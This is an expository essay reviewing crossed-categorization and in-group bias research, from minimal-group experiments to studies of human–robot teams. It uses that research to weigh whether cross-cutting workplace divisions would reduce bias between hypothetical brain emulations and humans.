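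Reminding participants of a larger shared group seems to help people who share only one of their two groups, but perhaps only when the division is minor. In *Crossed categorization in common ingroup contexts*, Crisp, Walsh and Hewstone told participants in three experiments about a larger group that included everyone. When the groups were artificial, or real but of little importance to participants, the additive pattern disappeared and participants rejected only people who were outside both of their groups. When the groups were real and mattered to participants, the additive pattern remained. If the boundary between humans and emulations mattered a great deal, telling both sides that they were all colleagues might change little.

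The pattern can also depend on what the experimenter measures. In *Crossed-categorization, evaluation, and face recognition* (2010), participants' evaluations of faces followed the additive pattern, but they best recognised the faces of people who shared both groups with them. An emulation might think moderately well of the humans in her department but find them harder to recognise than the emulations there.

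### How the definition of bias changes the result

Two teams, Migdal, Hewstone and Mullen and Urban and Miller, published meta-analyses of this research in 1998. Later psychologists cite them as evidence that people prefer double in-group members to mixed targets, and mixed targets to double out-group members. That ordering does not show whether crossing has reduced bias, because that would require a comparison with simple categorization. In *Differential Evaluation of Crossed Category Groups*, Crisp and Hewstone (1999) reviewed the experiments that bore on this question and found as much evidence for a reduction as against it.

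A third meta-analysis, *Crossed categorization versus simple categorization and intergroup evaluations* (Mullen, Migdal and Hewstone, 2001), compared the two directly. It found that crossing can raise or lower in-group bias, depending on how researchers define it. The additive row of the table shows how both results are possible.

Suppose an emulation in a firm without departments gives other emulations a score of 7 and humans 5.5, a bias of 1.5. The firm then creates two departments, Claims and Sales, each with both humans and emulations. She now gives 7 to emulations in her own department, 6 to emulations in the other department and humans in her own, and 5 to humans in the other department.

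- One way to measure her bias is to compare all emulations with all humans. Emulations average 6.5 and humans average 5.5, so bias has fallen from 1.5 to 1.
- Another is to compare those who share both groups with those who share neither. The gap is 7 minus 5, so bias has risen from 1.5 to 2.

Her behaviour is the same in both calculations, but a researcher who used the first would recommend crossed divisions, while one who used the second might warn against them.

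An additive pattern does not by itself mean that crossing has helped. Suppose the human–emulation boundary kept its full weight of 1.5 and the departments added another division of equal weight. Her scores would be 7, 5.5, 5.5 and 4, which is still an additive pattern. The average penalty for being human would still be 1.5, and the gap between the extremes would be 3. The average penalty falls only if people care less about the human–emulation boundary once there is a second one.

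Prati, Crisp and Rubini similarly report in *40 Years of Multiple Social Categorization* that the 2001 meta-analysis found less bias against mixed targets and more against the double out-group than in simple categorization. They quote the meta-analysis's conclusion that crossing may increase, decrease or redirect bias but "does not eliminate ingroup bias by any definition of the term".

The right measure depends on how the humans are distributed across departments. In the crossed firm, any given emulation shares a department with half the humans, so the average fairly describes how she treats humans. In the aligned and nested firms, she shares no group with any human, so the higher bias against the double out-group could apply to all of them. With the invented scores, she would rate them 5, compared with 5.5 in a firm with no departments.

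This is a reason to doubt that every division among emulations would help humans. A nested division might make humans seem more foreign, because they would be outsiders by department as well as by the kind of mind they have. The inference is not conclusive, because in most experiments the double out-group belongs to the rival group on both dimensions, whereas the nested firm's human board is a third party to the rivalry between Claims and Sales. Even if the emulations were more biased against humans, their divisions might make it harder for them to act on that bias.

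Mullen and colleagues also report that bias was greater when the judge's own group was a smaller share of the total, as it also is in simple categorization. If this held for emulations and humans, the few humans would be more biased than the many emulations, and small clans would be more biased than large ones. But a laboratory minority is very different from a minority of one in a thousand, and mild bias in a huge majority could do far more harm than strong bias in a small minority.

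They also found that bias in crossed experiments was no greater with real groups than with artificial ones, although real groups do produce more bias in simple categorization. This gives some support for generalising from experiments with red and blue pens. But the result is an average over many kinds of real group, so it doesn't rule out exceptions where one category dominates.

### Why the experiments disagree

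Crisp thought that some of the disagreement came from missing baselines and statistical comparisons. Crisp, Hewstone and Rubin tried to fix this in *Does multiple categorization reduce intergroup bias?* (2001). In one experiment, described in The Psychologist, they randomly assigned participants to artificial groups and asked them to divide points between people, using the same kind of form as the original minimal group experiments. Participants were as biased against someone who shared one of their two groups as they were against an outsider when people were divided in only one way, and they were more biased against someone who shared neither group.

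Crisp had found much the same in his doctoral research, in which the same people rated members of an out-group before and after learning about a second group membership. Discovering a shared group did not reduce their bias, but discovering another difference increased it. If this is right, a common employer might reduce bias between humans and emulations less than different employers would increase it.

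Crisp and Farr (2004) offer an explanation in *Moderation of Intergroup Memory Bias via Crossed Categorization*. Negative information attracts more attention than positive information, so for a mixed target, being an outsider in one respect may outweigh being an insider in another. They also argue that such experiments do not address Doise's question, which was what happens to the original division, say between red and blue, once people have noticed that some blues share another group with them. Most experimenters had instead asked how people judge a particular combination, such as "blue and circular".

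To test Doise's version, Crisp and Farr had 42 female undergraduates estimate how many shapes of each kind appeared on a series of slides. They then told every participant that she was better at estimating red shapes than blue ones. They told some participants that they were also better with circles than with four-sided shapes. Each participant then wrote about an imagined person who was better with blue shapes. For some, this was the only group the person was assigned to. For others, the person was also better with circles, and so shared a group with the participant, or better with four-sided shapes, and so differed from her in a second way.

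Next, each participant read two personality profiles, one of a "red" person and one of a "blue" person, with equal numbers of good and bad traits. Later she had to recall them. Crisp and Farr counted how many traits she recalled that suited a biased view, meaning good traits of the red person and bad traits of the blue one:

| What the participant had written about | Traits recalled that suit a biased view | Traits recalled that contradict it |
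|---|---|---|
| A blue person | 1.87 | 1.77 |
| A blue person who shared her second group | 1.50 | 1.97 |
| A blue person who differed on that too | 2.42 | 2.04 |

Participants who had thought about a shared group recalled fewer traits that suited a biased view than the other participants did, and the difference was statistically significant. But the test combined the other two conditions, so part of the difference came from the high score of those who had thought about a second difference. Compared with the simple condition alone, the drop was about a third of one trait, in groups of 15. The simple condition also showed almost no bias to begin with, as in Brown and Turner's experiment 25 years earlier. The direction of the result supports Doise, but an experiment this small can't establish how much crossing helps.

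Crisp and Farr also measured memory within one short session. Remembering slightly fewer bad things about a stranger is very different from refusing to help rob him, and humans would need that kind of restraint from emulations.

### More than two memberships

Emulations could divide along more than two dimensions, so experiments with only two may not be the best guide. In their second experiment, Crisp, Hewstone and Rubin asked students about people from Cardiff and Bristol universities. For some participants, they also described these people using four more categories, such as being psychologists, women or residents of university housing. Participants given five categories showed less bias than those given one, and this was equally true whether people from the other university shared all the extra categories or differed on all of them.

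The researchers think the participants stopped using categories. Two categories are still a useful way to summarize a stranger, but when there are five, it is easier to think of the stranger as an individual. In support of this, participants in the five-category conditions thought less in terms of two distinct groups, and that change statistically accounted for their more favorable view of the outsiders. Prati and colleagues estimate that people can use at most about four categories at once.

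Emulations can already be classified in five ways, by kind of mind, clan, employer, speed and hardware owner. If people kept all five in mind, they might stop thinking in terms of humans and emulations, even where the divisions lined up. But the experimenter pointed out five categories to the participants, which does not happen in ordinary life. A law about emulations would draw attention to only one of an emulation's five categories.

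Prati and colleagues also warn that people who come to see an outsider as an individual may treat that person as an exception and not change their view of the outsider's group, as Ines might with Paul.

The number of groups on a single dimension may matter too. Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, divided participants into three groups, with no second grouping crossing them, and found no significant in-group bias. The nested firm also has three groups (Claims, Sales and the human board), which gives some hope that nested divisions could reduce rivalry between "us" and "them". A larger experiment published in 2026 casts doubt on this.

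### Recent experiments

Houf and Schwieren (2026), in *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, studied 376 people at two German universities, about 60 in each of six conditions, and registered their plans in advance. They measured favouritism privately to reduce the risk that participants would do what they thought the experimenters wanted. In each of 60 rounds, the participant silently picked a cup, rolled a die at home, and put a coin in one of the cups according to a rule that depended on the roll. Each cup belonged to another person. Nobody else could see the die or know which cup the participant had picked, so she could favour a cup without anyone being able to prove it. Over many rounds, favouritism showed up as more coins in the favoured person's cup than chance would predict.

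Members of the in-group had chosen the same painting as the participant, attended the same university, joined the same online session and completed a task in the same small group. Members of the out-group shared none of these. Some conditions also included a "middle group" that shared one or two.

When the middle group shared both the painting and the university with participants, they ranked the three groups. If they had followed the rule, each group's cup would have received 10 of the 30 coins. On average, the in-group's cup received about 11.8, the middle group's 9.7 and the out-group's 8.5. The middle group's result did not differ significantly from 10. When the middle group shared only the painting or only the university, participants treated it like the out-group. Sharing the painting and the session, but not the university, did not produce the full ranking either.

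Houf and Schwieren conclude that people need a minimum amount of overlap before they distinguish a partial insider from an outsider. This contradicts the simple additive pattern, in which every shared group helps a little. It also bears on emulations more closely than the two-dimensional experiments do. If only kind of mind and department count, a human in Claims shares one of two groups with the emulations there. If clan and speed also count, he shares one of four, which was too little overlap in this experiment.

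In the first half, participants treated the middle group like the out-group. They began to separate the two only in the second half, after reading the instructions again. A single short experiment may therefore underestimate how finely people can distinguish between groups once they are used to a situation. The effects were small, and so were the stakes. The in-group gained less than two coins out of thirty, and each coin was worth ten cents.

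Other recent work has not settled on a threshold. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* (Espín, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments in which participants dealt with people who shared none, one or two of their groups. Hong and colleagues, Uğurlar and colleagues, and Imada and colleagues all found that favouritism rose with the number of shared groups, as in the additive pattern. Imada's team used two artificial groups and found that people cooperated with insiders mainly because they expected insiders to cooperate in return. If that is the main reason, a record of humans and emulations keeping their bargains might matter more than a shared label. *Increased complexity of social category markers leads to diverse rule-based categorizations* (2025) reports that people sort others by more varied rules, and show less bias, when the signs of group membership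 are more complex.

Espín and colleagues ran their own experiment at 14 centres of a job-training programme in Spain. Of the 194 participants, 112 had grown up under legal guardianship, a background that carries a stigma there. Each played a game with someone from the same centre and someone from another centre, choosing whether to cooperate at some risk to themselves. On average, they did not favour their own centre. But the more people at their centre had grown up under guardianship, the less they cooperated with others from that centre. This was true even of participants who had grown up under guardianship themselves.

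In every pattern in the table, people like each other at least as much when they share a group as when they don't. These participants show that sharing a group can make people like each other less if the group has a bad reputation. If society treated emulations as property or as second-rate copies, some of them might prefer to deal with humans, which would make a bloc of emulations less likely.

Espín and colleagues also cite Kranton and colleagues, who found that some people, whom they call "groupy", favour their own side however the experimenter divides them, while others hardly do so at all. These differences average out in a human population. With as few originals as Hanson expects, they might not, so the average laboratory participant may be a poor guide to how emulations would behave. A clan of a million copies of a groupy person might favour its own side in every division, while a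 clan copied from someone who ignores such labels might not care whether someone was human.

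## When one boundary matters more than the other

In most of those experiments, the two groupings mattered about equally, and neither mattered much. For an emulation who works in Claims, the boundary between humans and emulations would matter more than her department. It would affect what she could own, how fast she could think and whether a landlord could switch her off, while her department affects the size of her bonus.

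Suppose an emulation in Claims subtracts three points from a colleague for being human and half a point for working in Sales, a rival department. She would then prefer an emulation in Sales to the human at the next desk. If the penalties were equal, the two would tie. The departments still cut across the divide between humans and emulations, but they would protect humans very little if she had to choose a side.

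### Religion, gender and language outside the laboratory

Real divisions can be this unequal. Hewstone, Islam and Judd's *Models of crossed categorization and intergroup relations* (1993) describes two studies of Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh, where Muslims are the majority. In the first, each participant evaluated one of four groups, then rated how much its members differed from one another. The groups were Bangladeshi Muslims, Bangladeshi Hindus, Indian Muslims and Indian Hindus. The second study extended the first with new measures and, according to Brown, also considered language.

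Religion and nationality both affected the evaluations, but religion dominated. According to Brown, participants always judged people of their own religion positively and rated people of the other religion much lower, even those who shared their nationality or language. These results suggest that a Muslim in Dhaka would tend to think better of Muslims across the border than of Hindu fellow citizens. Sharing a country matters more to people than sharing a pen colour, but it still did little to soften the religious division.

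Participants also tended to see members of the other religion as all alike, but only in countries where their own religion was the dominant majority. If the same pattern held between emulations and humans, emulations in a large and secure majority might come to see humans as all alike, while humans continued to notice differences among emulations.

Brown describes two more cases in which one division outweighed another. In one, Brewer and colleagues (1987) asked Cantonese children in Hong Kong how much they liked eight imaginary children, a boy and a girl from each of four ethnic groups. Gender mattered most, and the children liked a Cantonese child of the opposite sex no better than an Indian child of their own sex.

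In the other case, Joly and colleagues (1993) asked academics in Canada what to pay six applicants for a research job, on a scale from $19 to $25 per interview. Four had equally good CVs and differed only in sex and in whether they spoke English or French. The other two, both men, had clearly weaker CVs. Among applicants with good CVs, respondents offered English speakers about $23.55 on average and French speakers $22.35. They offered a French-speaking man with a good CV only 20 cents more than an English-speaking man with a weak one. They offered women slightly more than men, but this gap was smaller than the one between English and French speakers. Even French-speaking respondents showed some bias against French speakers.

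No single kind of division dominates everywhere. Religion is often decisive in Northern Ireland, Lebanon and the Indian subcontinent, but Iran and Iraq, both Muslim countries, fought each other through most of the 1980s. A division can also matter more to some members of a society than to others. In northern India, Hagendoorn and Henke (1991) found that upper-class and upper-caste Hindus and Muslims tended to look down on people of the other religion, while lower-status people of both religions cared much less about religion or status. So the boundary between humans and emulations need not dominate, and it might dominate among rich emulations but not poor ones.

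### Jobs that cross a group boundary or repeat it

Marcus-Newhall and colleagues (1993) came closest to testing the crossed insurance firm against the aligned one. They formed teams from members of two groups and gave them roles in a shared task. In the crossed condition, members of both groups held each role. In the other condition, which the researchers called convergent, each group had a different role. Participants in the crossed condition saw their teammates as more similar to one another and favoured their own group less when they later allocated rewards.

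The comparison does not show whether crossing the roles reduced bias or aligning them increased it. Either would be a reason to prefer a firm where humans and emulations do the same jobs over one where all the humans are in Sales. But the experiment had no nested condition, so it does not show what happens when all the humans sit on the board.

The researchers suspected that crossing had worked because participants did not dislike the task and could get to know their teammates as individuals. In a second experiment, they changed the procedure in ways likely to make the task unpleasant and the contact impersonal, and the advantage of crossed roles disappeared. This result is discouraging for mixed teams of emulations and humans. If an emulation running at a thousand times human speed must wait most of a working day for each reply from a human teammate, she may come to resent the task and learn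 little about the teammate.

The second experiment changed both things at once, so it cannot show which mattered. Later work suggests that personal contact may not be essential. *Cooperative Interaction and Intergroup Bias* reports two studies that varied the groups' relative sizes and their roles. In both, members of minorities and majorities were less biased when the roles crossed than when they converged. In the second, this held even though participants had not interacted during the task beforehand. Resentment of the task may therefore have been more harmful than the lack of contact. If so, managers could help by designing jobs in which fast emulations rarely have to wait for humans, though this might leave the two with little to do together.

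Crossing can also annoy the larger group. Bettencourt, Molix and colleagues, in *Numerical representation and cross-cut role assignments*, studied why majorities sometimes think worse of the other group when roles cross than when they converge. They found that majority members had more favourable attitudes when the crossed arrangement restored their numerical advantage, perhaps because majorities dislike losing it.

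In the insurance firm, a four-person team with two humans and two emulations would end the emulations' nine-to-one majority. A ten-person team with one human would keep it, and the emulations might find that easier to accept. But the lone human would have little influence, and most of the work would happen without him.

### Confusing one speaker with another

Some experiments suggest that even a powerful division can fade within minutes. In *Can race be erased?*, Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) challenged the view that people automatically register the race of everyone they meet. They argued that our ancestors travelled on foot, so they would almost never have met people from populations distant enough to count as another race. But our ancestors did need to know who would side with whom. The researchers therefore proposed that people notice race only because it helps predict alliances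 in the societies they grow up in. If so, people should notice race less when something else predicts alliances better.

They tested this with a memory task. Students read a heated conversation between eight young men, shown on a screen as 24 sentences, each displayed for 8.5 seconds beside a photograph of the speaker. The students knew that the men belonged to two rival basketball teams that had been in a fight, and were told only to form an impression of each man. Each team had two black and two white players. After a minute on something else, the students took a surprise test in which they had to match each sentence to its speaker.

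The measure depends on their mistakes. A student who has forgotten who spoke a sentence, but remembers that the speaker was black, will probably guess another black player. If she remembers his team instead, she will probably guess one of his teammates. If she remembers neither, her wrong guesses should show no pattern.

Each man had only one teammate of his own race, but there were two men in each of the other three combinations of team and race. The researchers therefore halved the number of mistakes in those three. For each category, they then subtracted the mistakes between men of different teams or races from the mistakes between men of the same team or race, and converted the difference to an effect size. A score of 0 means that the students did not sort people by that category, and scores closer to 1 mean that they sorted more strongly.

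When all the men wore the same colour shirt, so that only their words revealed their teams, the students sorted them more by race (0.67) than by team (0.31). When each team had its own shirt colour, sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49. In a repeat with new photographs, sorting by race fell from 0.57 to 0.15, too low to distinguish from no sorting. When the teams mixed men and women instead of races, the coloured shirts reduced sorting by sex only from 0.91 to 0.84.

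In the firm, a visible sign of department might similarly lead people to think of a colleague as someone from Claims before they think of her as an emulation. How strongly the finding supports this depends on whether later research has confirmed it.

### Replications and disputes

Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the race experiment online with 463 people in the United States, following a preregistered plan. Sorting by race fell, but much less than before. They estimated the shirts' effect on it at 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original experiments. Their data were only 1.8 times as likely if the shirts reduced sorting by race as if the shirts made no difference, which is weak evidence of a reduction. An earlier attempt by Johnson and Cesario found a drop too small to be statistically significant.

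*The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct* (Pietraszewski, 2021) raises a more basic objection. The teams in the original experiment were racially mixed whether or not they wore different shirts. Because the researchers varied only the shirts, they could not tell what effect crossing race with team had. They also used a faulty correction for chance.

Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison with 396 students. Some saw the same faces in the same coloured shirts, making hostile remarks that gave no hint of any teams. They did not sort the speakers by shirt colour, so colour alone was not enough. Other students saw a quarrel between mixed teams. The table gives the main results alongside the earlier ones:

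| Experiment | What changed | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, original photographs | Teams got their own shirt colours | 0.67 to 0.49 | 0.91 to 0.84 |
| 2001, new photographs | Teams got their own shirt colours | 0.57 to 0.15 | not tested |
| 2014 replication | Teams got their own shirt colours | 0.53 to 0.40 | not tested |
| 2021, football teams | Speakers belonged to teams | 0.75 to 0.53 | 0.80 to 0.82 |
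| 2021, basketball teams | Speakers belonged to teams | 0.75 to 0.49 | 0.80 to 0.71 |
| 2021, basketball teams, shirts visible in the memory test | Speakers belonged to teams | 0.75 to −0.07 | 0.80 to 0.62 |

The last row probably exaggerates the effect. The shirts were still visible, so students could match a sentence to a team without remembering the speaker, which inflates sorting by team and may reduce sorting by anything else. The two rows above it are better evidence, and they suggest that a crossing membership can reduce sorting by race by only about a third.

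Researchers also disagree about why race fades. Kurzban and colleagues thought it fades because it is a stand-in for alliances, whereas sex is a basic category that people track for its own sake. But *How malleable is categorization by race?*, a set of five studies, found that strongly signalled crossing alliances reduced sorting by gender as well as by race. Race also faded when the situation encouraged people to compare the categories, even though the signs of alliance stayed the same. The paper concludes that categories in general compete with one another, and that race and alliances are only one example.

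Human ancestors never met an emulation, so by Kurzban and colleagues' reasoning the boundary between emulations and humans should behave more like race than sex, and should fade if it stopped predicting who sides with whom. But an emulation would encounter differences in speed and legal status every day, and these could keep the boundary useful for many purposes besides predicting alliances. If categories compete in general, that usefulness could keep the boundary strong even among emulations and humans who usually cooperate.

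In *Priming Race*, Pietraszewski (2016) tested whether people in these situations stop registering race, or register it but don't use it. Participants still registered race, but suppressed it when recalling who had spoken. Mixed departments might likewise keep people from thinking about the human–emulation boundary for years without removing it.

The students in all these experiments also belonged to neither team and had nothing to gain or lose. Confusing two speakers is very different from discriminating against one of them. *The crossed-categorization hypothesis* crossed race with gender and found that people can categorize others less strongly without becoming less biased.

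### Overlaps that people do not see

A division may cut across the boundary between emulations and humans without people seeing it that way. Roccas and Brewer's *Social Identity Complexity* (2002) examines how people think about their own group memberships. Someone with a complex social identity recognises and accepts that her groups contain different people, while someone with a simpler one thinks of them as containing more or less the same people.

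Suppose two emulations, Ada and Bea, work in Claims, a department that is half human. Ada sees the humans there as her own people because they work in Claims, but as outsiders because they aren't emulations. Bea thinks of Claims as an emulation department with some humans in it, so "we in Claims" and "we emulations" mean nearly the same thing to her. Both belong to a department that cuts across the divide between emulations and humans, but only Ada is likely to feel torn when her two groups disagree.

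Roccas and Brewer's initial studies linked complexity to people's values and tolerance of outsiders, and supported their prediction that stress would affect complexity. Two surveys in Northern Ireland, described in *Antecedents and consequences of social identity complexity* (2009), examined one kind of threat, the fear that one's group will lose what makes it distinctive. People who felt this threat more strongly tended to have simpler identities, while people with more contact across the group divide tended to have more complex ones. Those with more complex identities had more favourable attitudes toward the other group.

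These are correlations, and the causation could run in more than one direction. People who dislike the other side may avoid its members and feel more threatened by them. But if threat does simplify identities, humans would be especially vulnerable, because a machine with a neighbour's memories and sense of humour would directly challenge the idea that human minds are distinctive. Humans might respond by thinking of their town, church or profession as human, even after emulations had joined it.

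### Whom the danger comes from

Theorists from Simmel onward expected an outside threat to unite a group, but the effect on a crossed division should depend on where the danger comes from. A danger to both sides could bring them together. In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) describe a newspaper report from New York a month after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A group of black and Latino boys who had regarded the mostly white local police as enemies no longer viewed them with suspicion. One boy, who had thought of himself as just black, said he now felt American "more than ever". Emulations and humans might similarly draw together against a computer virus that threatened both power stations and emulation hardware. However, a few boys' comments to a reporter are weak evidence, and the report could not show how long the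 change lasted.

The same researchers found that sorting by race can fall even when the groups are not in conflict. They replaced the quarrelling basketball players with members of two racially mixed charity groups, all in the same grey shirt, who chatted amiably about building houses and providing nutritional support. Students still sorted the speakers by charity, and sorted them less by race than students who saw a matching conversation without the groups. In some versions, sorting by race disappeared, but sorting by sex did not change.

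Pietraszewski's 2021 experiment showed that hostility between mixed teams can also weaken a boundary that cuts across them. When the speakers had no teams, hostile remarks produced only slightly more sorting by race than pleasant ones (0.75 compared with 0.69). This suggests that anger alone does not make people fall back on racial categories, though the students were watching strangers argue and were in no danger themselves.

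For humans, the most important case is a threat that follows the dominant boundary, such as a law against emulations or a plan to seize human property. The Iran-Iraq war is a rough parallel, with nationality as the boundary and Islam as the shared membership. In Brown's account, military and territorial conflict overrode any bond of religion. One war cannot show how often this happens, but together with the Northern Irish surveys, it suggests that crossing is more likely to weaken under such a threat than to hold. A direct test would threaten participants along the dominant boundary and then compare crossed with aligned roles.

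### Memberships that people claim

In a more hopeful example from a survey of Americans, a shared identity went along with more relationships across a strong boundary. *Identity Override* (Horowitz and Gomez, 2018) used a national study that began with school pupils in 1994 and interviewed them again in 2008 and 2009, when they were 24 to 32 years old. The data covered 20,318 sexual or romantic partnerships among 10,281 people, and the racial mix of their friends.

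Respondents who identified as gay, lesbian or bisexual were more likely than heterosexuals to have had a partner of another race. They had also had more such partners, and their friends were more racially diverse. But people who had had same-sex partners and called themselves completely heterosexual did not differ detectably from other heterosexuals. According to Stewart (2018), the pattern in relationships remained after Horowitz and Gomez controlled for other demographic differences and for whether people lived in cities.

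Horowitz and Gomez argue that a shared identity can override a racial boundary if it is central to how people see themselves, includes people of different races and is one they actively claim. A common explanation for interracial same-sex couples is that people with fewer potential partners cannot be as choosy about race, but this does not easily explain the more diverse friendships, or why people with same-sex partners who did not claim the identity showed no difference. Another possible explanation, which the survey cannot rule out, is that people willing to claim a stigmatised identity are also more willing to ignore social pressure about race.

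If Horowitz and Gomez are right, an employer may be a poor choice of crossing membership, because many people work for a company without thinking of it as part of who they are. Emulations would start with better memberships, since a copy of a gay man or a devout Catholic would wake up with that identity and could share it with millions of humans. Those humans might not accept the copy as one of them, though, and a shared identity would do little to protect humans if only one side recognised it.

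The basketball and Bangladesh results can both be right if people rely on whichever membership best predicts who will side with whom. In the basketball experiments, a player's team predicted whom he would defend and his race did not. In Bangladesh, people could presumably still learn something about one another from religion that they could not learn from nationality. A second membership is therefore most likely to weaken a dominant boundary when it better predicts who will help whom, and when people on both sides of the boundary claim it. Work that people do not resent should help too. People are likely to ignore the second membership if it is a formality, or if the dispute is about the dominant boundary itself.

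The board's plan to halve the speed of every emulation would cause a dispute of the second kind. At first, the emulations' best guess is that emulations oppose the plan and humans don't. If the ten humans in the crossed firm openly object to losing part of their bonuses, being human no longer shows which side someone is on. If the humans only grumble to each other, the emulations have no reason to change their guess.

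## Experiments that cross teams and cultures with the human–machine boundary

Psychologists have no emulations to study, so they put people and robots on mixed teams, or give a machine something in common with a person, and measure how much the human–machine boundary still matters. These machines are imperfect substitutes for emulations because the robots have no childhood memories and language models learn from the writing of millions of people instead of copying one person. Most of the experiments also measure how humans treat machines, whereas Caplan worried about how emulations would treat humans. Only the work on language models comes close to addressing his concern.

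### Robot teammates and human opponents

Marlena Fraune, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, has run several experiments that resemble the crossed firm. In the first, published with two colleagues in 2017, two teams competed, each with two humans and two robots. The robots were less than a foot tall and shaped like an upturned cup, with a head and two eyes. Participants treated the robots on their own team better than the humans on the other team.

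*Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) repeated the experiment with 81 students and described it in more detail. Some students had humanoid robots that greeted them in English. Others had wheeled robots that had the body of a robot vacuum cleaner and only beeped. Each student and robot wore a red or blue armband.

In each round, the players guessed the price of an item such as a couch or a watch. The computer averaged each team's guesses, and the team closer to the real price won. One member of the winning team then had to assign each of the eight players a noise blast of a different volume, supposedly from 80 to 135 decibels. The experimenter told participants that the robots heard much as humans do and would find the noise about as unpleasant. In fact, each student played alone, the other players' responses were simulated, and the noise never exceeded 100 decibels.

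Students chose softer noise blasts for teammates than for opponents, and softer blasts for humans than for robots. When the two preferences conflicted, students usually favored their team, giving robot teammates softer blasts than human opponents. Team accounted for 59% of the variation in volume left after setting other effects aside, and the difference between humans and robots accounted for 18%. These figures were calculated separately and are not shares of one total. Teams that the experimenter had created at random that day therefore affected the students' choices more than the human–machine boundary did, even when someone had to suffer as a result.

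The questionnaire results are less encouraging. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The last two columns, calculated from those averages, show how much lower players were rated for being opponents and for being robots.

| What students rated | Human teammate | Robot teammate | Human opponent | Robot opponent | Penalty for being an opponent | Penalty for being a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
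| Feeling part of a group with the player | 5.41 | 4.49 | 3.73 | 3.59 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Liking the player | 6.20 | 5.64 | 5.57 | 5.32 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Positive emotions, such as respect and sympathy | 4.04 | 3.49 | 3.74 | 3.38 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Team mattered most for the feeling of belonging together, but the human–machine boundary mattered more for positive emotions, where the effect of team was too small to be statistically significant. Students with the beeping robots felt less positive about their robot teammates than about their human opponents. They also rated human opponents as much more capable of feeling than robot teammates (5.46 compared with 3.67), though they drew no clear distinction when Fraune asked who had felt pain from the blasts. People can apparently side with a machine against a human without feeling much for the machine. If emulations sided with their human colleagues in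 the same way, the alliance might last only while they were competing on the same side.

Students gave softer blasts to teammates they found more useful. This is only a correlation, but it is a bad sign for the idle humans in Hanson's scenario.

The simulated teammates may also have taught students to be loyal, because their blasts were about 15% softer for their own side. This probably does not explain the result, since participants in an earlier version favoured their teammates before hearing any blasts from other players. Earlier work also found that it made little difference whether a team of four had one robot or three, but those ratios are far from a society with thousands of emulations for each human.

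Collins, Fraune and colleagues (2024), in *Ties That Bind*, ran the game with Japanese students and found that they, like the Americans, favoured the humans and robots on their own team. The Japanese students treated robots better than the Americans had and saw them as more humanlike. But no participant in either country risked losing a job to a robot teammate. *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) notes that fear of being replaced could affect how people react to robots at work. That fear would be well founded in a firm that could copy its best emulation.

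### A shared culture or a shared guess

Culture usually lasts longer than team membership, and an emulation would start with the culture of the person it was copied from. De Melo, Terada and Santos (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, tested a much weaker form of shared culture by giving a machine a face that looked Japanese or American.

They recruited 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan to play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 5 points, and if neither did, each got 4. If only one cooperated, that player got 2 and the other got 7. In any single round, a player therefore scored more by not cooperating, whatever the other player did. Each point became a ticket in a lottery for about $30. The researchers told some participants that they were playing another person and the rest that they were playing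 an autonomous machine. Everyone actually played the same program, which did not cooperate in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move.

Participants cooperated with supposed humans 41.15% of the time and with supposed machines 34.45% of the time when the face on the screen looked like someone from the other country. When the face looked like someone from their own country, the researchers detected no gap. They conclude that a shared culture can offset the bias against machines.

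The result is weaker than it sounds, because the gap in the first case only just reached statistical significance and the researchers analysed the two cases separately, without testing directly whether one gap was smaller than the other. Their averages also imply that participants cooperated with both humans and machines from their own culture about 37% of the time. Sharing a culture went with about three percentage points more cooperation with machines and about four fewer with humans. De Melo and colleagues noticed that participants tended to cooperate more with foreign humans than with their compatriots when the faces showed no emotion, and suggest that some may have overcompensated to avoid seeming prejudiced. The gap closed, but people were no more cooperative overall. Equal treatment would do little to protect a human whose property depends on the goodwill of emulations if the emulations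 treated everyone badly.

Facial expressions made more difference than culture. Cooperative faces smiled after both players had cooperated and showed regret after taking advantage of the participant. Competitive faces smiled after taking advantage and showed regret after mutual cooperation. Participants cooperated about 45% of the time with cooperative faces and 29% with competitive ones. Cooperative expressions also removed the detectable gap between humans and machines from the other culture, while neutral and competitive ones did not. This fits the idea, from the basketball experiments on race, that people care less about a category when they have a better sign of who will cooperate with them. An emulation could show regret that it really felt, but it would have to slow down enough for a human to see the expression.

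An even slighter similarity can be enough to produce favouritism. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues asked 500 people to guess whether the number of dots on a screen was above or below a given figure. Participants then allocated resources to another agent, supposedly a human or an AI, that had made the same guess or the opposite one. They favoured agents that had guessed as they did, by about the same amount for humans and AIs, although the researchers had expected more discrimination against the AI. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 12 (the maximum), the two conditions differed by about 0.05, far too little to distinguish from zero.

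Each participant dealt with only a human or only an AI, so nobody had to choose between them. Students in Fraune's game had to make that choice, and the human–machine boundary still had some effect. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that their participants knew so little about the AI that it seemed much like another person.

### Machines that bring humans together

A visible group of machines might also change how humans treat each other. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) proposed that robots make the differences between humans look small. Christians and Muslims, for example, have different beliefs, but both are made of flesh and blood. The researchers call this sense of closeness to all humans "panhumanism" and looked for it in six studies with 3,312 participants.

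In one study, 729 people imagined being treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 workers shown in photographs. In the all-human community, White participants gave Black and Asian workers an average of $4.37 less than White workers. When the community also included robots, the gap fell to $1.50. The drop was statistically significant, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

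Another study asked 599 people how they would feel about immigrants and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation in various roles, such as their doctor or their child's spouse. The half who also had to rate a humanoid robot for the same roles rated the human groups nearly 8 points higher on a 100-point scale. This could be a simple contrast effect, though. After imagining a robot in these roles, people may find almost any human acceptable without feeling closer to humanity.

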